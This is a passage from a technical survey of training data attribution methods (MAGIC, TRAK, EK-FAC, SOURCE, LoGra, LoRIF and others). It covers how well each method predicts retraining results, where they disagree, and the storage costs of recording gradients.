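With all of this, a researcher can recompute every later state, so intermediate checkpoints save time but add no information. When the main run in *MathaMAGICal* hit a time limit at step 88,788, the researchers resumed it from the stored parameters, optimizer state, position in the data and state of the random number generator.

### Why training must be smooth

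Determinism guarantees the correct derivative for the run, but that derivative may still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, they often got infinite values. MAGIC requires smooth training, meaning a small change in the examples' weights changes the metagradient only slightly. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should then roughly double its effect.

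AdamW as usually written is not smooth because it divides by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, and the slope of a square root goes to infinity at zero. For a parameter with gradients around $10^{-6}$, $\hat v_t$ is about $10^{-12}$ and the slope of the root is 500,000. The remedy is a small constant inside the root, which makes the divisor $\varepsilon+\sqrt{\hat v_t+\varepsilon_{\text{root}}}$. With $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}=10^{-6}$, the slope falls to 500.

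The design of the network also affects smoothness. Engstrom and colleagues measured smoothness by training on the original data, on slightly altered data, and on data altered twice as much. They then checked whether each parameter moved in the same direction both times, giving more weight to parameters that moved further. For a ResNet-9 image classifier, training was smoother with wider layers, with values normalized before each nonlinear function instead of after it, and with the final outputs scaled down. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly.

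But developers have to make such changes before training. For a finished model whose training was not smooth, an exact replay would return the correct derivative, but that derivative might predict almost nothing. A replay of a smoother version would describe a different model. Some evidence suggests that findings carry over between the two. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 2.5% of the training images for a smooth classifier, which cut its accuracy from 92% to 78%. The same images cut a standard classifier's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. The effect of a large, deliberately harmful change carried over, but that is a much easier test than ranking ordinary examples.

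Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training are enough to make the rest of the run smooth. But a replay that starts after those steps can't attribute anything to the data used in them.

### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with EK-FAC influence functions and with TRAK, which replaces the network with a simpler model built around its final parameters. The table gives the LDS when they removed a random 1% of the training data:

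| Model and training data | Queries | MAGIC | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 50 images | 0.96 | about 0.25 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,608 Wikitext passages | 50 passages | near 1 | below 0.4 |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on about 300,000 instruction examples | 32 exam questions | 0.97 | no better than chance |

MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, while the baselines' predictions were not even of the right order of magnitude.

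The comparison favours MAGIC because every retrained model had the same starting parameters and data order as the original. MAGIC is designed to predict the result of such a run, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC estimate what training would produce on average. Still, a method that explains one particular model has to predict these results, and the baselines failed to. A bigger limitation is that both language models were only fine-tuned, and for Gemma this meant training a small set of added weights.

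### Many queries at once

For one query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on an A100 processor and was much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC. But every query needs its own replay, so 500 queries would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs, while the other two methods would need hardly any more computation than for one query.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces this computation by replaying combinations of queries. If one query's scores for three examples are (3, 1, 0) and another's are (1, −1, 2), replaying the sum of the two queries returns (4, 0, 2). One replay can't separate the two queries' scores, but replays of several different combinations contain much of the information about all the queries. The method approximates each query's scores by the closest mixture of the replayed results. It finds this mixture by pairing every replay with a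 forward pass, which carries a change in the data weights through training to the final parameters.

There are two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE tries to recover the full table of scores with the smallest total squared error. SPELL tries to maximize the average LDS, so it gives queries with small scores as much importance as those with large ones. These are the results for 500 queries, with 1% of the data removed:

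| Replays | Method | LDS, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | LDS, language model on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | MAGE | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 50 | SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | MAGE | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 | MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL keeps about half of MAGIC's score with a fifth of the replays. Replaying 100 of the queries and approximating the rest from those did worse, scoring 0.34 and 0.41. But someone who cares about only a few outputs would do better to replay each of them in full.

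MAGE recovers the table of scores far better than you would expect from its LDS, because some queries have much larger scores than others. On CIFAR-10, a quarter of the 1,000 queries accounted for 99.2% of the table's total squared size. With 500 replays, MAGE's error over the whole table was 0.45%, but its average error per query was 45%. Users can tell in advance whether their queries' scores will differ this much in size, since the length of a query's gradient almost perfectly predicted the size of its scores.

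### A language model trained from scratch

*MathaMAGICal* tested MAGIC on language models that learned a skill from scratch. The GPT-2-style models, with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and lines of code. It included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The models were then tested on 200 add-then-multiply problems, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them, while the main 152-million-parameter model solved all 200 a third of the way through training.

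The researchers computed the metagradients with a library described in *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). The library includes the first open-source implementation of MAGIC. They used the loss on the correct answers as the queries and blocks of 512 tokens as the training examples.

Replaying a full run of 30,518 steps on the smaller model failed. As the backward pass moved towards the start of training, $\Delta$ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.4% per step, a number grows by a factor of $10^{38}$, close to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, in about 22,000 steps. 44.7% of the blocks had infinite or undefined scores.

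Clipping $\Delta$ whenever it became too large removed the infinite values, but the clipped scores are no longer exact derivatives. Their LDS was 0.22 on one seed and 0.17 on another. Each figure comes from only 12 retrainings, so neither is distinguishable from zero.

More damping in the optimizer did not solve the problem. With $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ at $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-2}$, the model never learned arithmetic and solved none of the test problems, compared with 189 under the usual recipe. In short stretches of training, setting $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ to zero gave infinite scores, while $10^{-6}$ gave an LDS of 0.96. Muon, another optimizer, preserved the model's ability to do arithmetic and gave an LDS of 0.84 over a short stretch.

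The researchers therefore turned to short windows. Each starts from a checkpoint, trains for a limited number of steps and attributes only those steps:

| Model | Steps | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 25 | 512 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 86 million | 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 86 million | 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 86 million | 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 86 million | 400 | 256 | −0.08 |
| 152 million | 100 | 512 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

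Longer windows clearly did worse. Smaller batches also seemed to hurt, but most of the windows with smaller batches had more steps, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. On six of these windows, comparing gradients at the starting checkpoint gave an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21, while MAGIC gave at least 0.57. This is good evidence that following the later steps improves the LDS, even when there are few of them.

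For the larger model, each window used 25,600 blocks that the original run had not yet reached, batches eight times as large as the original run's, and a constant learning rate. The scores are accurate for these short continuations, but they don't measure what any block did during the original 91,553 steps.

### Rankings that do not survive a new seed

The scores of individual blocks were also specific to one run. The rank correlation between two sets of scores for the same blocks was 0.00 to 0.08 when the seed changed, and −0.01 to 0.09 when the batch size, optimizer or damping changed. The most influential 5% of blocks in one run overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance.

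Ilyas and Engstrom point out that someone interested in the average effect of an example can average MAGIC's scores over many seeds. These correlations suggest this would take a lot of compute. If scores from two runs correlate at 0.05, it would take roughly 80 runs for the averaged scores to correlate at 0.9 with the true average.

Patterns among the four arithmetic formats were more stable. Across seeds and settings, worked examples and isolated facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. But they were just as overrepresented among the most harmful 5%, so the pattern shows that the model was sensitive to these formats, not that they helped.

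To find out which formats helped, the researchers deleted each one and continued training from the point where the skill first appeared:

| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

The order matches that of the formats among the most helpful blocks. With four formats, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24. The worked examples also used the same format as the test, so removing them may have taken away the answer format as well as the arithmetic.

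### What an exact derivative cannot predict

Even where MAGIC works, it gives a straight-line prediction. In the toy model at the start of this section, it was right about removing either example alone, but it fails when both go:

| Removed | Predicted final parameter | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |

B had no effect in the original run because A had already moved the parameter to B's target. Without A, B would have changed the parameter. Even an exact derivative contains no information about this effect.

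In real networks, the error grows with the amount of data removed. For the ResNet-9 in the sketching experiments, MAGIC's LDS fell from 0.91 with 1% removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. The LDS stayed above 0.99 for the language model on TinyStories, perhaps because that model was only fine-tuned, for 256 steps at a very low learning rate. Deng and colleagues did not extend their formula for spotting unreliable scores to MAGIC, so users have to retrain to find out how far they can trust a prediction.

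Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, objects that extra computation cannot reduce the error from adding up separate effects. Tests that remove random examples may also understate this error. An artist who asks what a model would produce without their work wants to remove many closely related examples, and these are the most likely to substitute for one another, as A and B did.

Gunn's alternative keeps higher-order terms. In the toy model, a term for removing A and B together supplies the missing 1. A real model has far too many such terms to compute separately, so each pass trains the model with a random change to all the weights and records how the parameters respond to the first, second and higher powers of that change. A prediction combines the results of many passes. The passes run forwards, so they don't need stored states, and the user can choose the query afterwards.

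The proof assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, which Gunn checked only in a small set of experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model. The number of passes also grows with the inverse square of the error. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.1 takes about 100 passes and an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000. Each pass is slower than an ordinary training run.

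## Do the estimates predict what retraining shows?

MAGIC's near-perfect scores come from a test that repeated the original training run with some of the data removed. Researchers test other methods in other ways, and what counts as the correct answer depends on the test.

Suppose the model can recite the poem that occurs twice in the training text after training on at least one copy, and its output scores 1 if it can and 0 if it can't. Deleting one copy changes nothing, so the leave-one-out effect is 0. If researchers instead retrain on random halves of the data, a copy makes a difference only when the other copy is missing, which happens half the time, so its average effect is 0.5. If each subset leaves out only 1% of the data, the average effect is 0.01. All three values are correct, each for a different amount of removed data. A method that gives each copy 0.5 would do well on the half-data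 test but fail to predict the effect of deleting a single copy.

| Test | What researchers change | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves, several seeds | Half the examples and the data order | The average output of the retrained models |
| Small removals from one run | About 1% of the examples | The output of a rerun with the same seed and data order |
| One step of one run | One example's gradient at one step | The output at the end of that run |
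| Search for a known source | Nothing after training | Examples that contain the fact or construction |
| Data selection or filtering | The next model's training set | The next model's behaviour |
| Rewriting | The answers in selected examples | The retrained model's behaviour |

The LDS can be measured with more than one of these designs. Hong and colleagues left out half the data each time, while EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, left out 1% for *bergson-smollm2-lds-8k*, its set of retrained GPT-2 models.

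### Fragility and fading

In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with the results of retraining and called influence functions fragile. According to Bae and colleagues, the accuracy of the estimates in that study depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay, the method of inverting the Hessian and the choice of query. Many researchers then switched to indirect tests, such as whether a method finds deliberately corrupted examples. Bae and colleagues object that such tests make it hard to tell whether a change to the algorithm, such as a better way of inverting the Hessian, has improved the estimates.

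Later work explained part of the failure. Bae and colleagues showed that the estimates match a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Hong and colleagues cite two other explanations. Epifano and colleagues attributed part of the failure to the design of the tests, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues traced much of the leave-one-out error to randomness in the starting parameters and in training.

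To remove the randomness, Schioppa and colleagues started every run from the same checkpoint and used the same batches in the same order. They computed influence scores at that checkpoint for every pair of 32 training examples and 16 test examples. For each training example, they then continued training with that example's weight slightly reduced and recorded how each test loss differed from that of an unaltered run. This gave 512 differences to compare with the scores at every step. They repeated the experiment nine times with different examples.

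For BERT trained to classify sentence sentiment, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and stayed around zero. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it started lower and declined steadily.

Their explanation is that the two runs drift apart exponentially, so an estimate that assumes a small gap must eventually fail. In a separate experiment with BERT, the gap between the parameters grew faster at first, then doubled each time the sum of the learning rates over all steps rose by another 0.005 to 0.023. At a learning rate of 0.00002, that would be roughly every 270 to 1,200 steps.

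But this experiment was a difficult test for the scores, because they were computed from the starting checkpoint and contained no information about later batches. MAGIC, which uses the later batches, has since predicted the results of full CIFAR-10 training runs for a network designed to train smoothly. Predictive accuracy therefore doesn't have to fade, although MAGIC's disappeared within 400 steps on a language model trained from scratch.

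To correct a wrong prediction, Schioppa and colleagues relabelled the 50 training examples that most supported it and trained on them for up to 50 steps. For BERT, this worked much better than using random examples, but for the ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2%. The scores had also predicted the ResNet's losses less well.

### Better curvature and average retraining

Random seeds matter less in Hong and colleagues' experiments, because they trained 50 models on each of 100 random halves of the data. The size of an approximation's error was a poor guide to how much it lowered the LDS. The table divides up the total error and the total drop in LDS between the full Hessian and K-FAC, for networks with eight layers:

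| Shortcut | Share of error, 10 passes | Share of LDS drop, 10 passes | Share of error, 1,000 passes | Share of LDS drop, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of the Hessian | 4% | 72% | under 1% | 5% |
| Ignoring curvature between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

After 10 passes, the Gauss-Newton matrix was close to the Hessian by this measure, but using it caused most of the drop in score. EK-FAC added far more error, yet it scored slightly better than the more exact matrix it replaced. A better curvature approximation therefore may not improve the attributions by a similar amount. The differences between methods also narrowed as the networks converged.

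Hong and colleagues discarded directions with very small curvature instead of using damping, and they did not test how much the results depended on the cutoff. Nearly everyone who applies influence functions to large models uses damping, so the ranking of shortcuts may be different in practice.

### What a near tie says about checkpoints

EK-FAC uses only the final model, while SOURCE applies the same kind of curvature estimate to several checkpoints. Comparing them therefore shows what the checkpoints add.

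EleutherAI's *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state* repeats an experiment from the work that introduced SOURCE. The model trained on 4,656 documents for three passes, or 1,746 steps, at a constant learning rate. EleutherAI saved a checkpoint every 291 steps, retrained models on random halves of the data with five seeds, and tested 481 queries. Quirke and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, but followed Ilyas and Engstrom's recipe:

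| | EleutherAI | Quirke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 8 | 64 |
| Queries | 481 | 50 |
| EK-FAC, LDS | 0.468 ± 0.015 | 0.257 ± 0.015 |
| SOURCE, LDS | 0.476 ± 0.015 | 0.387 ± 0.039 |

On EleutherAI's test, SOURCE's extra computation brought almost no improvement. The difference of 0.008 is well within the uncertainty, and noise in the retrained models is unlikely to be hiding a large advantage. If noise limited even a perfect method to a score of 0.6, correcting for it would widen the difference only to about 0.013.

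The near tie between SOURCE and influence functions suggests that the gradients and curvature changed too little during this run to affect the rankings much. If an example's gradient and the curvature are the same in every segment, SOURCE's segments add up to a damped influence function for the whole run. GPT-2 was already trained when this run began, the learning rate never changed, and the model went through the same documents three times. The result is weak evidence for how the two methods would compare in pretraining, where gradients and curvature can change a great deal, or in staged training, where SOURCE has beaten influence functions.

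The other GPT-2 experiment shows that checkpoints can help even in fine-tuning. Nobody has explained why SOURCE led there but not in EleutherAI's replication. MAGIC scored 0.983 in the same experiment, so the retrained models probably followed the original data order, whereas EleutherAI averaged over seeds. But SOURCE estimates an average over data orders, so this difference should have favoured it in EleutherAI's test. The batch sizes and other training settings also differed. An experiment that changed one of these at a time would take little compute at this scale.

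### Searching for a known source

Sindlinger and colleagues avoided repeated retraining by comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test queries that only the full model got right, and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences came from the removed set. To focus on the construction itself, they ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on an almost identical incorrect one.

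With the best method for each construction, up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the right use of "there" with a quantifier, as in "there are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, scored 100% on the reflexives, because the word that distinguished the correct sentences from the incorrect ones was also the word to search for. For facts, influence methods reached at most 35% on one text collection and 26% on Wikipedia.

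The low figures for facts may not reflect errors in the methods. Removing the sentences that linked the two names in each fact lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia-supported facts by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, so the model had evidently learned most of the facts it got right from other text. Of the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for a fact, 66% on average mentioned only one of the two names. K-FAC may have ranked these sentences highly by mistake, or they may have made the answer more likely. Deleting them and retraining would help show which, but Sindlinger and colleagues deleted only the sentences they had identified in advance. They also used a single seed.

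Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, moved further from retraining. They argue that the LDS is too expensive for large language models and doesn't measure whether attribution is useful. Their benchmark has three tasks:

- Choose training data. For pretraining, a model trains on the selected text for 200 steps from a checkpoint and then takes seven standard tests. For fine-tuning, the method selects examples to improve a particular skill, such as mathematics.
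- Find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. A harder version adds refusals of toxic requests to the harmless data, which look similar to the unsafe examples.
- Find the training text that supports a fact. To stop keyword search from winning too easily, one version replaces names, for example Microsoft with Google.

No method was best at everything. Simple alternatives, including ordinary text classifiers, sometimes matched or beat attribution. Scores for finding unsafe examples fell substantially when the refusals were added. Jiao and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which applications need attribution.

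The benchmark is a reasonable guide for cleaning a dataset. But a classifier can recognize a toxic conversation without any information about what the model learned from it, so a high score on that task is weak evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing an example.

### Agreement between methods

The choice of method would matter less if several methods gave similar rankings. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. Four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate text-embedding models and three used word overlap. For every combination of model and dataset, they compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents.

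Methods from different families agreed poorly. The rank correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. Within families, only the two embedding methods consistently produced similar rankings. The pattern was similar for all the models.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. The gradient methods predicted an influence function's ranking of each pair well, even though they had almost no rank correlation with it on average. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement about the relative importance of documents.

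High predictability with a correlation near zero probably means that the methods agree on some queries and nearly reverse each other on others. The predictor is fitted separately for each query, so it can learn to reverse the scores. If two methods rank four documents A, B, C, D and D, C, B, A, their rank correlation is −1, but a predictor that has learned the reversal gets every pair right. If the methods agree perfectly on another query, their average correlation across the two queries is 0 and their predictability is 100%. This would be a serious problem for anyone using one method as a substitute for the other, because a reversed ranking swaps helpful and harmful examples.

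The comparison included no retraining, so it can't show which methods are right. It did find that different methods can produce different lists of influential documents. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Luo and colleagues first compared deleting and rewriting on unanswerable questions, then repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples estimated to help refusal most and the 2.5% estimated to harm it most, and also selected a random 2.5%. The table shows average scores across five tests of harmful requests, where higher is safer. The unaltered model averaged 0.805.

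| Change | Most helpful | Most harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | 0.786 | 0.800 | 0.799 |
| Delete | 0.792 | 0.798 | 0.772 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.849 | 0.818 | 0.797 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.455 | 0.549 | 0.549 |

Neither doubling the weight of the helpful examples nor deleting the harmful ones made the model safer, although the influence estimates predicted that both would. Deleting random examples had a larger effect than any deletion or reweighting guided by influence, so the differences in the first two rows are probably noise.

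Rewriting the helpful examples moved the scores in the intended direction whether the new answers encouraged or discouraged refusal, and generally by more than rewriting random ones. But when the new answers discouraged refusal, rewriting random examples worsened the score about as much as rewriting helpful ones on one of the five tests, and more on another. When the new answers encouraged refusal, the score on a test that includes harmless requests fell from 0.516 to 0.252 because the model refused too much.

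These results don't support the influence function's prediction, because the formula estimates the effect of changing an example's weight, and a new answer changes the example's gradient. Rewriting an example teaches the model something new, while deleting it only removes what the old answer taught, which the model may also have learned from the rest of the data.

Luo and colleagues compared this way of choosing examples with a simpler one for unanswerable questions, which selected the examples whose activations in the model most strongly indicated that the question was unanswerable. Rewriting these examples to discourage declining worked about as well as rewriting the influential ones. Rewriting them to encourage declining worked much less well, probably because many already had responses declining to answer, which left little to change.

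### Learning from subsets instead of gradients

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, start from the subsets that other researchers use for testing. The method works as follows:

1. Assign the training examples to many overlapping subsets.
2. For each subset, learn a small adjustment that uses the frozen model's activations to change its output. The adjustment should improve predictions on that subset and leave other predictions alone.
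3. Apply every adjustment to the query and record how much its loss changes.
4. Find scores for individual examples that add up to these changes, with as few non-zero scores as possible.

The last step is needed because there are far more examples than subsets. Suppose the subsets {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C, D} change the query's loss by 2, 2 and 0. Scores of 2 for A and 0 for the rest fit these results, but so do scores of 1, 1, 1 and −2 for A, B, C and D. STRIDE selects the first solution because the absolute values of its scores add up to 2 rather than 5.

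In the largest setting, the method had to recover scores for 11.4 million examples from 1,000 subsets. Recovering them can work only if a few examples account for most of the effect on each query. Dagli and colleagues report that influence was concentrated in this way in their datasets. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many passages in larger models, which would make recovery much harder.

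The paper describes the adjustments as fitted to the results of actual retraining, but its training procedure doesn't use any retrained models. Each adjustment is closer to a very limited form of fine-tuning on its subset. Whether it resembles retraining is a question for the LDS, which Dagli and colleagues measured with 256 subsets and 500 queries for models they had pretrained:

| Method | 286 million parameters | 537 million | 897 million | 1.38 billion |
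|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| AirRep, a learned scoring model | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | too slow |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |

STRIDE scored highest at every model size and took 9.9 hours on the largest model, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGra. On fine-tuned models, it beat AirRep on two datasets and lost to it on two. But a rank correlation of 0.17 is low, and most of the variation between retrained models remained unexplained. Dagli and colleagues did not compare STRIDE with EK-FAC, SOURCE or MAGIC in these tests, so it was measured only against fairly weak methods.

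### Models too large to retrain

Tests on small models show that scores computed from the final weights are not a reliable substitute for deleting one example and retraining a neural network. They also show that better curvature estimates usually improve predictions of the average result of retraining, and that following every training step can predict a particular run very well when the run is short or smooth. They don't establish how much using a few checkpoints helps, since the two GPT-2 experiments gave conflicting results.

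Researchers can run fewer retraining checks on larger models. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of its training data. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly about that subject, and scored every token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This is good evidence that the selected tokens mattered as a group, but it doesn't show whether the ranking within that group was right, and it covers only fine-tuning.

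Most researchers could not run even a modest LDS test on a fully pretrained model of this kind. If training on half the data halved Olmo 3's 56-day training time and $2.75 million cost, 100 retrainings with only one seed per subset would take more than seven years on the same cluster and cost about $140 million.

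## What must be recorded while the model trains?

Methods that follow a training run step by step need each example's gradient at the parameters the model had when it trained on that example. Ordinary training doesn't save these gradients and only uses their average over the batch to update the parameters.

Suppose a model has one parameter and trains by SGD with a learning rate of 0.1. If a batch has two examples with gradients 3 and −1, the average gradient is 1, so the parameter falls by 0.1. A batch with gradients 1 and 1 gives the same update. The examples contribute −0.15 and +0.05 to the change in the first batch and −0.05 each in the second, but nobody can tell from the parameters which batch was used.

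AdamW's moments can't distinguish the two batches. They are running averages of the batch gradient and its square, both of which are 1 for either batch. A running average of the examples' separately squared gradients would distinguish them, because the first batch would contribute 5 and the second 1, but AdamW squares the gradient only after averaging over the batch.

We can recover the batch gradient from the first moment before and after a step. If $\beta_1$ is 0.9 and the moment rises from 0.5 to 0.55, the new gradient was $(0.55-0.9\times0.5)/0.1=1$. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recovers batch gradients from recorded moments in this way. But we still can't work out how much each example contributed to the gradient, because each parameter gives only one equation, with as many unknowns as there are examples in the batch.

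### What a researcher can work out later

This argument applies only to someone who has nothing but the weights and moments. A gradient depends on the example and the parameters, so anyone who has both can recompute it.

| What the researcher wants | What it takes |
|---|---|
| An example's gradient at a saved checkpoint | The example and the checkpoint |
| Its exact gradient between checkpoints | A replay from the previous checkpoint, with the optimizer state, data order, random seeds and code |
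| Its approximate gradient between checkpoints | The example and a nearby checkpoint |
| The step at which the model trained on it | The data order, or the seed and code that produced it |
| Any gradient of an example that the developer has deleted | A record made before the deletion |

The approximation in the third row can be poor. An example with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-4)^2$ has gradient $\theta-4$. If the model trained on it at $\theta=2$, the true gradient was −2, but checkpoints saved at $\theta=0$ and $\theta=3$ would give −4 and −1. TracIn and SOURCE are both subject to errors of this kind, and saving checkpoints more often reduces them.

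Wang and colleagues save a compressed gradient for every example at every step to compute data value embeddings. Saving gradients is convenient, but an exact method can do without it. MAGIC, for example, obtains exact derivatives by replaying training. If training was not deterministic, however, the exact gradients between checkpoints can't be recovered unless they were saved during training.

The only record every step-by-step method needs is when the model saw each example, which takes little space. Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens of initial pretraining data would make 5.5 billion texts of 1,000 tokens each. A list of step numbers would take 44 GB at eight bytes per text, less than one copy of the model's 32 billion parameters.

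### Sixteen petabytes

One full gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB in half precision, at two bytes per number (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*). Storing one for each of a million training examples would take 16 petabytes.

Each example's gradient is as large as the model, so saving the gradients for a batch of 500 examples takes as much space as 500 copies of the parameters. A single checkpoint, together with the data, is enough to recompute all of them. Saving full gradients for a whole run therefore never makes sense, and only compressed records are a practical alternative to frequent checkpoints.

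Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimate in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that computing every training gradient once often costs more than $1 million for a large language model. Researchers can pay this only once if they store the gradients in compressed form, then read them from disk for later queries instead of recomputing them.

### Keeping the factors

The first way to save space is to store a linear layer's input $a$ and output gradient $g$, which training computes anyway, instead of the gradient of its weights. This loses no accuracy because the weight gradient at one position in a text is the table of products $g\,a^\top$, the same structure that K-FAC uses. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that table has 16.8 million entries, while $a$ and $g$ together contain only 8,192 numbers.

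But a text has many positions, and its gradient is the sum of their tables. With $T$ positions, $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, the factors take $T(M+P)$ numbers and the full gradient takes $MP$. Liu and colleagues note that the factors are smaller only if $T<MP/(M+P)$. For this layer, that limit is 2,048 positions, and at 512 positions the factors take a quarter of the space of the full gradient. If every layer were like this one, the 16 GB would shrink to 4 GB per example, still far too much to store for a million examples.

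The factors can also be used to compare gradients without building them. Suppose one example has $a=(1,2)$ and $g=(3,-1)$, and another has $a=(2,1)$ and $g=(1,1)$. The inner product of the two inputs is 4 and that of the two output gradients is 2, so the inner product of the full gradients is $4\times2=8$. Texts with many positions require this calculation for every pair of positions, so the amount of computation grows with the square of their length. For long texts, building the full gradients can take less computation. Liu and colleagues' software estimates how much computation each method needs for each layer and uses the one that needs less.

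### Random projection

Further compression loses some information. Random projection replaces a gradient's entries with a smaller number of random sums of those entries. Take the gradients $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$, whose inner product is 5. Adding the two entries of each gradient gives 4 and 3, with a product of 12. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives 2 and −1, with a product of −2. The average of 12 and −2 is 5, the original inner product. Each product is a very rough estimate, but the average over thousands of them is close.

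Nautiyal (2026) calculates in *Traceprop* that, for 100,000 examples and 4,096 random sums, the estimated inner products of gradients scaled to length 1 should all be within about 0.21 of the true values. This is the worst case over all pairs, and a typical error is around $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. But the worst case matters when most gradients are nearly unrelated to the query, because a few large errors can put the wrong examples at the top of the list.

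Park and colleagues built TRAK on this idea:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's output for each training example, and project it to a few thousand numbers.
2. Use those numbers as the inputs of a logistic regression that approximates the network, and compute influence there, where the curvature matrix is small enough to invert.
3. Repeat this for several models trained on random subsets of the data, and average the results.
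4. Set the smallest scores to zero.

On image and text classifiers, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as datamodels, which fit their scores to thousands of retrained models, and took on average over 100 times less computation. TRAK averages its scores over several separately trained models to smooth out differences between random seeds. Using several checkpoints from one run instead saves computation.

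For a model with 8 billion parameters, the random matrix that projects the gradient to 4,000 numbers would have 32 trillion entries and take up 128 terabytes. Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, reduces this to about 1 GB by projecting the factors $a$ and $g$ instead. If it shrinks each factor from 4,096 numbers to 64, their products form a table of 4,096 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the full gradient never has to be formed. They also released LogIX, a software package that collects these quantities through hooks, small functions that run whenever a layer computes its output or gradient.

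LoGra processed up to 6,500 times as many examples per second as EK-FAC on Llama 3 8B and a billion-token dataset. Much of the difference probably arises because LoGra reads stored gradients, while EK-FAC recomputes them.

### Low-rank storage

LoGra's accuracy depends heavily on how much it keeps, and *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) keeps more in the same space by compressing each projected table a second time. For example, a table with rows $(2, 4)$ and $(1, 2.1)$ is nearly the product of the column $(2, 1)$ and the row $(1, 2)$, so the method can store the column and the row instead. For a 64 by 64 table, this takes 128 numbers rather than 4,096. This works because the gradient tables of neural networks are often close to such a product, or to the sum of a few.

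With LoRIF, quadrupling the number of entries in the projected table only doubles the storage. Using a larger table improved the scores more than approximating a smaller one more closely. LoRIF also keeps only the leading directions of the curvature matrix, because the full matrix would be too large for these bigger tables.

Li and colleagues tested the methods on a small GPT-2 model trained on about 233,000 texts, with 487 queries:

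| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing gradients | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| LoGra | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| LoRIF | 0.139 | 4 GiB | 3 s |

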